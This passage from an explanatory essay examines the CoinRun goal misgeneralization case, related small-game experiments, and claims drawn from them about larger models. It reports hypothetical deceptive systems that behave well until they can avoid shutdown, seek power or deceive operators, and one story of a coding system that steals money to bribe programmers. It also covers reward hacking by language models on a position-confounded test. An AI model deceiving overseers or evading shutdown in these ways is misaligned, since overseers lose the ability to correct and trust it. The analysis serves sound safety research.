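The objection still has force against saying that the agent got the goal "wrong", which suggests that it drew a bad conclusion from its training. Its rewards supported the end of the level exactly as well as they supported the coin, so its goal was wrong only by comparison with what the researchers wanted. "A correct reward" is similarly ambiguous. The code was correct wherever the coin might be, and the agent earned every reward it received, but those rewards weren't enough to teach it the difference between the coin and the end of the level.

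Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization unavoidable in CoinRun if the inductive biases of the learning method don't match the intended behaviour, because the link between situations and rewards is underspecified.

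## Missing information or the learner's bias: what changing the levels shows

On this account, the agent failed both because the levels left the goal ambiguous and because the learning method favoured running right. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to weigh such causes.

Ngo begins with the score test but finds it unreliable when the new situation is very different from training, because the original reward may extend to it in several reasonable ways. He therefore asks what caused the misbehaviour. The agent doesn't train in the new situation, so its behaviour there depends only on the rewards it received in training and how it generalizes from them. He calls a failure outer if the main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was inductive biases.

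Ngo suggests classifying a failure by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent it. If correcting a few rewards would have had a big effect, the failure is clearly outer. If the learner's bias is so strong that rewards that would prevent the failure are very hard to find, the failure is clearly inner. He describes the classification as rough, since rewards and biases both contribute to everything an agent does.

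### Correcting the rewards on the old levels

The rewards on the original CoinRun levels were correct, because the agent earned points only by touching the coin. Changing them wouldn't help, because while the coin is at the end of the level, a reward based on what the character does can't favour getting the coin over reaching the end. A bonus for getting closer to the coin would also reward getting closer to the wall, and a penalty for reaching the end would also punish getting the coin.

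By Ngo's test, the failure is inner. He calls such a failure inner because a strong bias resists correction, but the rewards in CoinRun wouldn't correct even a very slight bias. The test can't distinguish a learner that keeps its bias despite contrary evidence from one that never received such evidence.

Changing the levels does distinguish missing information from the learner's bias. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few levels without changing the reward rule, and the agent's behaviour changed a great deal. If those levels count as corrected training data, a few corrections had a large effect, so the failure looks outer. Ngo wrote about changing rewards, not levels, so on the stricter reading, where only changes to the rewards count, the failure is inner.

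The classification may also change with time. Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. If these worked, trainers could reward the agent on the old levels only when it was responding to the coin, and the same failure would count as an outer one. He considers this an advantage of his definition, because turning an inner failure into an outer one that is easier to understand is a step towards fixing it.

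### What 2,000 levels changed

In Langosco and colleagues' 2% experiment, about 2,000 of the training levels had randomly placed coins. If the agents played all levels equally often, they spent about 4 million of their 200 million training steps on those levels.

They lost little reward by running past the coin, even on those levels. A runner with the 59.13% success rate of Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent would miss the coin on about 820 of the 2,000 levels, or 0.8% of the whole training set. Some of those coins are hard for any agent to get. The retrained coin-seeker succeeded 71.70% of the time, so a runner would miss the reward on only about 250 more levels than the coin-seeker, or 0.25% of the set. Averaged over all 100,000 levels, the difference is about 0.025 points out of 10.

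These figures are rough because they combine results from two teams. But the penalty for running past the coin must have been small, and it still changed most of the behaviour. A strong bias towards running right would have persisted despite it. The missing information was therefore a large part of the cause, in the sense that supplying a very small amount of it mostly removed the problem.

Missing information can't have been the whole cause. With the coin always at the end, Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several random seeds. The agents of Shah and colleagues, averaged over ten seeds, scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or not. If each run had been equally likely to produce a coin-seeker or a runner, about half of those ten agents would have gone for visible coins and raised the average. Something in the learning method or the game favoured running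 right when the rewards were the same for both behaviours.

Langosco and colleagues tested no share of moved coins between 0 and 2%, so the smallest share that would be enough is unknown. That share can be very different in other games.

### Games in which the rewards did separate the goals

In several games, agents didn't learn the intended goal even when their rewards separated it from the proxy, which suggests that missing information isn't all that matters.

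In one environment, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the end. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in stages from size 1 to size 16. With even a few squares in the region, a mouse that went only to the exact corner would miss the cheese on most training levels. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but the researchers were somewhat surprised that they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

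The larger regions ruled out the exact corner as the goal, but they did not rule out heading for the upper right and then taking any cheese nearby. A mouse that did this would earn almost the full reward in training and fail when the cheese was at the bottom left.

In DeepMind's CoinRun replication, by contrast, spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to go for it wherever it was placed. The difference may arise because running right brings most moved coins into view, so an agent only has to learn to take a coin when it sees one. In the maze, heading for the upper right may never bring the mouse near the cheese. The two teams also used different networks and learning methods, which may explain some of the difference.

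The keys-and-chests agent never earned a reward for collecting keys, but Langosco and colleagues found that on levels with more keys than it needed, it routinely collected all of them before opening the last chests. This delay would have lowered its discounted score, because later rewards count for less. Sometimes it spent the rest of an attempt trying to collect the keys in its inventory display, which were only pictures of keys it already had.

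Collecting every key was a good policy in training, though, because there were more chests than keys and every key could open one. The agent had evidence that keys gave no reward by themselves, but it never lost reward by collecting too many.

The same is largely true of the gridworld with apples, shields and monsters that Shah and colleagues built. Its 14×14 board starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. During the short training attempts, "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" led to much the same moves. They describe a range of goals between these two, all of which would do well in training. In longer attempts, the agent ended up in the middle of this range and did not go only for shields.

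Letting attempts run for 100 steps helped, because that was long enough for the agent to destroy the monsters and go on playing without them. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained this way picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. They behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step attempts. More practice on short attempts would probably not have helped, since each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving.

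"Information about the goal" can therefore mean that the rewards differ between the goal and the proxy, or that the agent loses reward by acting on the proxy. Only a loss of reward creates training pressure to change an agent that already plays well.

| Training levels | Did the rewards separate goal and proxy? | Did acting on the proxy cost reward? | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | No | No | Ran to the end |
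| CoinRun, 2% of coins placed at random | Yes | On fewer than 2% of levels | Went for the coin much more often |
| Maze, cheese always in the corner | No | No | Went to the corner |
| Maze, cheese in a region around the corner | Yes | Going to the exact corner did, but heading for the upper right cost little | Used location until the region was quite large |
| Keys and chests, few keys | Yes | Hardly | Collected surplus keys |
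| Monsters, 25 steps | Yes | Hardly | Collected surplus shields |
| Monsters, 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Collected apples once the monsters were gone |

Even regularly losing reward may not be enough to correct the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes experiments in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from none to 10%, with 100% for comparison. Under standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, the mouse in a version of the cheese in the corner kept pursuing the corner until distinguishing levels were about 10% of the mixture. A version of keys and chests needed about the same share. In the third game, where the mouse had to tell cheese from a dish, 1% was enough.

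When levels designed to penalize going to the corner made up 1% of training, the mouse in the maze spent roughly 2 million of its 200 million steps on them and still went to the corner. In CoinRun, about 4 million steps on levels with a moved coin had already changed most of the agent's behaviour. The bias towards the proxy was probably stronger in the maze, though the games and the networks' inputs also differ.

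### Colour or shape

In the yellow-line maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the line at random, so location could not be the proxy. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding attempts in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

During training, a rule rewarding anything yellow would have given the same points on every level as a rule rewarding any line, so the rewards could not have produced this preference. The 89% therefore measures the learner's bias almost directly. With 102 trials, chance could move the figure by about six points either way.

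The preference depends on the whole training setup and is not a general property of neural networks. In the later study of a simplified version of this maze, changing the random seed could change the preference, and Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour.

Researchers can also shift the preference deliberately. In the game with the cheese and the dish, the two objects were in the same place on ordinary levels, and the reward was for the cheese. The network's input showed the cheese's position in one layer and the dish's position in six identical layers. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the extra layers were meant to encourage the agent to rely on the dish, which would make the misgeneralization clearer. These copies added no information about which object earned the reward.

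In both CoinRun and the yellow-line maze, the training rewards favoured neither goal. But in the maze, Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". Training didn't indicate which was meant, and a designer who wanted yellow things would call the same behaviour correct. In CoinRun, the written reward already applies when the coin is moved, so nobody has to decide afterwards what the designers wanted.

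### Why running right is easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues give two general reasons why an agent may learn a proxy more easily than the real goal. The proxy may depend on features that are simpler or suit the network better. It may also be denser, meaning the agent makes progress on it more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food or love. They also cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy.

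Density is easiest to understand in keys and chests, where the agent finds keys before it can open anything. In CoinRun, the agent can move right at almost every step but touches the coin only once per level. But it was never rewarded for moving right itself, so density could help only indirectly, through the critic's value estimates, which rose as the agent approached the end.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, explains the simplicity argument in more detail. Its two writers suspect that a simpler goal fixes fewer of a network's weights and leaves the rest free to vary. In a network with three weights, for example, the settings that produce a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one weight and a line if it fixes two. Training moves through the space of possible settings until it finds one that works, so it is more likely to hit the surface. The post reports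 no experiments, and its writers call these ideas guesses.

Their comparison for CoinRun is between "go to the end of the level" and "pick up coin and go to end of level". The second goal is bound to be more complex, since it includes the first. A fairer comparison is with "go to the coin", a phrase no longer than "go to the end". But CoinRun shows only part of the level at a time, so an agent looking for the coin has to run right until the coin appears and then steer towards it. Its policy is therefore the policy of an agent that runs to the end, plus a rule for reacting to coins. In CoinRun, this supports the simplicity argument better than their comparison does.

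A commenter under the post suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how much of the space each solution fills. This also fits CoinRun. An agent that starts by moving at random gets its first coins mainly by going right. By the time it runs and jumps well, it already collects nearly every reward on ordinary levels, so training has almost nothing left to correct.

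Another game by Shah and colleagues supports the idea that order matters. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. Agents first learned the simple policy of chopping whatever they could, which usually led to complete deforestation and a long period of almost no reward. Because of that loss, they then learned the more complicated policy of leaving trees standing when few remained. In CoinRun, running to the end of the level never led to such a loss during training.

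The simplicity and order-of-learning explanations predict the same result in CoinRun, so the existing experiments can't distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* proposes testing simplicity by training a few hundred networks, disturbing their weights slightly, and measuring how much freedom each solution has. Checking agents at intervals during training on the 2% levels would test order of learning, because it would show whether they first ran past coins and only later went for them.

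Neither explanation yet lets us predict the outcome in a new game. Shah and colleagues say that the idea of goal misgeneralization implies only that the intended and unintended goals are both possible, though inductive biases will usually make one much more likely.

### A repair without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues correctly say that their retrained agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), used no new reward information from the moved-coin levels. It did use pictures from at most 2,500 steps on those levels, and a person's choice between two guesses at the reward, which the researchers count as a single bit. Each example combined the two latest pictures, because the character has momentum, with a bar whose shade of grey recorded the move.

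The method fits the view that the old levels did not settle what the goal was. Both guesses, the coin and the right-hand side, matched the rewards the agent had already received. Pictures from the new levels showed that the coin could be somewhere other than the right-hand side, but a person had to say which guess was right.

The version that received no human choice trained on the average of the two guesses and got 65.42% of the coins, about midway between the standard agent and the version that was told which goal was intended. It had no more information about the intended goal than the standard agent, but it did better because it pursued both possibilities instead of settling on one. The original failure is therefore partly due to a learning method that commits to a single goal when several fit the training data.

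Shah and colleagues suggest a related remedy, keeping all the solutions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the solutions disagree. They warn that such a system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the solutions agree.

A missing comparison weakens the evidence from ACE. Both retrained agents had extra practice on moved-coin levels, and the standard agent had none. Armstrong and colleagues don't report results for an agent retrained the same way on the right-hand guess alone, which would show how much of the improvement came from the extra practice. The algorithm is also proprietary, and they say little about how it produces its guesses, so others can't easily check whether it would find the right two guesses in a game where nobody already knew the answer.

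### A repair that looks for the missing levels

The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* changes which levels the agent trains on, but not the reward rule. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. Suppose a CoinRun level has its coin on a ledge halfway along. If the best player would earn 9.5 after discounting and the runner earns 0, the runner's regret is 9.5. On an ordinary level, the coin is at the end, so a runner that plays well has almost no regret.

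In training, an adversary then picks levels on which the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. An agent that ignores the coin will get more and more levels where doing so lowers its reward. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the lowest achievable will come within *ε* of the best possible average score on any mixture of the available levels. An adversary that picked the lowest-scoring levels would be less useful, because it could choose unsolvable ones, from which the agent would learn nothing.

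The researchers tested two versions of the adversary in their mazes. One stores and replays levels with high estimated regret. The other also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The researchers estimated regret using either the best score the agent had achieved on the level or the exact best possible score, calculated by a program.

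In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version produced agents that generalized correctly when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, while standard training failed at that share. The editing adversary with exact regret estimates worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The agents had the same kind of network and the same reward rule as those from standard training, so the share of training spent on distinguishing levels decided whether the agent kept its bias towards the corner.

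The method has several ways of failing:

- Every other version had a share of distinguishing levels below which it still produced proxy-seeking agents. An adversary that only replays levels has to come across a distinguishing level before it can repeat it.
- In keys and chests, the editing adversary did worse than standard training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best scores. High scores are hard to get by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were misleading.
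- When no distinguishing levels existed at all, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese.
- Some trained agents had blind spots. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, there were positions where an agent still failed.

The researchers did not test the method on CoinRun, and its guarantee would be weaker there. The proof assumes that the agent has full information about the level, but the CoinRun picture shows only part of it. No agent can go straight to a coin it can't see, so some regret is unavoidable. The researchers extended the theorem to such games, but the extended version allows the agent to fall further short when the hardest mixture of levels has more unavoidable regret than the levels it eventually meets.

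An adversary also couldn't find a distinguishing level among those from the original CoinRun generator, because the generator never makes one. The runner would have almost no regret whichever levels the adversary replayed. The designers would have to let the adversary move the coin, and they would only think to do that if they already suspected that its position mattered. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty of training on more diverse data is anticipating, before deployment, which kinds of variety will matter.

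## Which wider claims the case can support

Writers on AI safety cite the CoinRun agent in arguments about systems far more capable than a small network that plays one game. In their 2021 post about the agent, jbkjr and Langosco, who moved the coin, said they wanted to convince machine-learning researchers in general that the problem it illustrates exists, much as the CoastRunners boat had drawn attention to badly specified rewards. Neel Nanda commented that a major strength of the boat clip was that it was funny and easy to share, and he suggested cutting the CoinRun videos into clips of five to ten seconds.

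The case has become a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, call it the "canonical example", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on AI risks, uses it to explain the term. According to the survey, the agent ignored the moved coin and went to the coin's original location. This is accurate for ordinary moved-coin levels, but when the wall was permeable, the agent ran straight past that location. The difference hardly affects the survey's claim, which is only that training can produce a misaligned system in this way. Other writers use the case to support much stronger claims.

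### Skills that carry over without the goal

The CoinRun case shows that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation and still miss the intended goal. Two teams using different networks and learning methods saw agents cross unfamiliar levels competently and run past the coin.

The same thing happens in other small games. In the maze games of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the proxy scores suggested that agents that failed at the true goal on distinguishing levels were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy. But skills didn't always carry over. In keys and chests, agents trained only on distinguishing levels, where keys are plentiful, did not score highly on ordinary levels, which have few keys and many chests.

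This claim is harder to apply outside reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning they can separate capabilities, which roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, from goals, which roughly correspond to the reward function. They find the two hard to separate in supervised learning, where a program learns to match labelled examples.

### Whether a correct reward guarantees the right goal

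Langosco and colleagues conclude that training a model on an objective doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to pursue it. The CoinRun agent supports this conclusion for rewards written in code, because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee.

The CoinRun agent never trained on levels where the coin had been moved, so it was never rewarded for choosing the coin over the end of the level. The case is therefore not evidence that agents learn the wrong goal even when their training includes the situations that matter. The agents that collected more shields and keys than they needed are somewhat better evidence for that claim, because pursuing the goal and pursuing the proxy earned them different rewards in training, though the difference was very small.

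*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cites the 2022 work for the claim that an agent given a benign goal "will not reliably do what the human meant by it". The claim is right if "reliably" means "in every situation the agent may meet", but too strong if it implies that agents usually go wrong. In DeepMind's replication, agents trained with the same reward rule went for the coin wherever it was, once its position in the training levels varied across the last 20% of their length.

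### How common the failure is

The experiments provide little evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were "deliberately designed" to display it. The CoinRun test was deliberate too, since the researchers found that the coin's position never varied in training and then varied it.

Langosco and colleagues do give a reason to expect the problem elsewhere. Almost every real-world task needs varied training, and proxies are common in complex environments, so the two conditions for the failure will often be met. The outcome then depends mostly on whether the learner's inductive biases favour the proxy. How often they do is an empirical question, and four hand-picked games are not enough evidence to answer it.

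Shah and colleagues describe a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another program, which looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report it for images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. Shah and colleagues suggest interpreting the programs as having the goals of detecting rulers and identifying hospitals. Nobody set out to produce these failures, so they show that training data can mislead a learner by accident. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a classifier only outputs a label and doesn't have to overcome obstacles to reach anything.

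To measure how often goal misgeneralization occurs, Shah and colleagues propose varying features in testing that stayed fixed during training and counting what fraction of them lead to it. They also want to know how the problem changes with scale.

Brown and Young's experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* are closer to this kind of systematic work, though they measured preferences rather than counting failures. Their agents trained in small mazes, many of them in two stages, first to reach one object and then another. These agents kept some preference for features of the first object, even when those features played no part in the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

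The CoinRun agent learned one task from scratch, which matters when generalizing from its behavior to other systems. Brown and Young point out that developers train the most advanced AI systems in several stages, including learning from text, imitating examples and reinforcement learning. An unintended goal in such a system could be left over from an earlier stage, a possibility the CoinRun experiment could not test.

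### Whether the agent searches for ways to reach its own goal

Some readers take the CoinRun result as evidence of *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model itself searches for actions that achieve some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. The 2021 post encouraged the association by presenting its subject through *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others that introduced mesa-optimization.

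Langosco and colleagues say that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", and that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization can each occur without the other. For example, a prediction system might search for ways to make accurate predictions, which is the right objective, and do so by making self-fulfilling prophecies. That would be mesa-optimization without a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues instead treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, but they agree that a model can misgeneralize without any explicit search.

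The CoinRun evidence can be explained without assuming that the agent searches through possible plans. An agent with a learned habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would behave much as this one did. The experiments on the critic and the permeable wall tested which features the network responded to, and none of them looked for a process that compares plans. The network may contain one, but nobody has shown that it does.

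*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, makes a different claim about the agent's inner workings. It calls studies of goal misgeneralization the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence" and uses CoinRun as its classic example. But "spontaneous" is misleading, because running to the end of the level earned the agent 10 points on every training level it completed. Training therefore reinforced the behaviour that later looked like a goal of its own. The word "goal" also implies more than the experiments show, since both teams use it for a target that describes what the agent does.

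### Whether the agent deceives anyone

Goal misgeneralization also appears in arguments about deceptive AI. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical, very capable systems. One does its task as the designers intended. The other has an undesired goal and knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves well until it can get away with behaving otherwise. Both behave the same way during training, even if the training objective is correct, so the designers can't tell which one they have.

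CoinRun illustrates one step in this argument. A runner and a coin-seeker earn the same rewards on ordinary levels, so the scores can't distinguish them. The reason is much simpler here, though, as both goals call for the same moves and the runner didn't need to hide anything to earn its training score.

Deception would also require the agent to know something about the people training it. Langosco and colleagues' agent chose its moves from a picture that showed nothing about designers, tests or being shut down, and didn't even include its score. There is no evidence that the agent knew what the researchers wanted.

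Both teams present deception as a possibility for future systems. Langosco and colleagues write that advanced systems with the wrong goal may tend to seek power and deceive their operators to achieve that goal. Shah and colleagues tell a story in which a coding system hides its intentions and steals money to bribe programmers. They call the story "quite implausible" as a prediction, but include it because they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

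### Whether competence makes the failure worse

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of skill. An agent that pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while an incompetent agent risks only accidents. In the 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco had called the competent kind "obviously riskier".

The argument is plausible, but the CoinRun scores don't support it. An agent that got stuck at the start of every moved-coin level would earn nothing. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, the skilled runner collected somewhat more moved coins than a crude policy that chose between three moves at random. So in this game, an agent competent at the wrong goal scored slightly better than an incompetent one.

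A definition of catastrophe proposed by Marklund and colleagues helps to explain why CoinRun can't test the argument. An agent's performance *V* is catastrophic to degree *η*, a number between 0 and 1, if

*V* ≤ *η* *V*⊥ + (1 − *η*) *V*∅

Here *V*∅ is the value of deploying no agent, and *V*⊥ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The idea is that people have usually improved their surroundings before an agent arrives, and a catastrophe undoes those improvements. In one of the paper's examples, a board on which people have already moved close to a square they like, *V*∅ is about 7.8 and *V*⊥ is 0. An agent whose performance there is 3.9 or lower destroys at least half of that value, which is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

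The definition is meaningful only when *V*∅ is greater than *V*⊥. In CoinRun, *V*∅ is 0 and no value can be lower, so the game doesn't meet this condition. It contains no earlier improvements that a misguided agent could undo.

Two examples from Shah and colleagues support the argument better. In the 3D world with coloured spheres, the agent followed a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and it collected more and more negative reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent could see its past rewards and still kept following. Its total reward was so low partly because the researchers had programmed the partner to use the worst possible order, which would happen in few real environments.

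In the tree-chopping game, the agent's own skill caused the deforestation. Before the agent had learned anything, there were usually about ten trees standing. Once it could chop well, it drove the trees to extinction, even in a version where they couldn't grow back after the last one was gone, so it could never recover.

Competence makes a wrong goal worse when the agent's skills can destroy something of value. The CoinRun agent's run to the right is harmless, so it is not evidence for or against this claim. The claim also doesn't imply that every competent failure is worse than every incompetent one, since an unskilled system in charge of dangerous machinery could do a great deal of harm by accident.

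### Cases in larger models

Mishra and colleagues produced a close parallel to CoinRun in language models, and they call the result goal misgeneralization. They used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on four-option multiple-choice versions of school mathematics problems, where the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions. For comparison, they also trained models on the same training questions with the answer positions shuffled.

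After training with the fixed position, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model chose option A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, about what guessing would achieve. The same model trained on shuffled questions got about 67% right. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights, fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy, so the same flaw in the training data didn't affect every model equally. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 was bigger than several models that failed less badly. All of these models are small compared with the most advanced systems, so we can't tell from these results how those systems would behave.

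As in CoinRun, we know what the reward would have been in the new situation. The reward code compares the chosen option with the correct one, so choosing A when the answer is C would have earned nothing for correctness. We also know this for a second test, because its 50 questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects that has an answer key. Some of the models still chose A much more often than the comparison models did on this test.

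A third test differs from the others because the maths training had no answer key for moral questions. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between a harmful option and honest work. The affected Qwen2.5 model chose the harmful option in 84% of attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Most people would say that honest work is the right answer, but someone would have to add that to a key before the reward code could score the choice, and another person might have written a different key.

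The label is also open to question here because always choosing option A takes no skill, unlike crossing a CoinRun level. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task that the model does almost perfectly, and always choosing A would hardly qualify. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of retained ability. On 66% of all test questions, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights chose a wrong option after writing reasoning that another language model judged to support the right answer.

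On about two-thirds of the questions, the model worked out the right answer but picked the wrong letter, compared with 6% after training on shuffled questions. The rate was 19% under a stricter check that looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, so the true rate is uncertain. This is closer than anything in CoinRun to a system that has the right answer available but acts on something else. It isn't deception, because anyone could read the reasoning.

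In an older case, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown values, which the model had to ask the user for. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked redundant questions like "What's 6?" before answering. There was no reward, since the model learned only from its prompt. But the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known, and that instruction settled what it should have done, much as the code does in CoinRun.

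It is much harder to say what the training signal would have favoured in *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject makes it misbehave on many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it alongside goal misgeneralization as another kind of unintended generalization, without saying that they are the same. Researchers have produced it with training data that includes harmful advice and examples of cheating on a reward. Such fine-tuning typically shows the model example answers and has no rule for scoring answers to unrelated questions. A set of harmful medical answers, for instance, might favour harmful answers on every subject or only on medicine. The examples also show bad behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent earned points only for doing what the researchers wanted.

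The same work cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that is closer to CoinRun in this respect. They showed that fine-tuning a model, even on benign data, can weaken its safety training. The benign examples didn't specify how the model should answer a harmful request.
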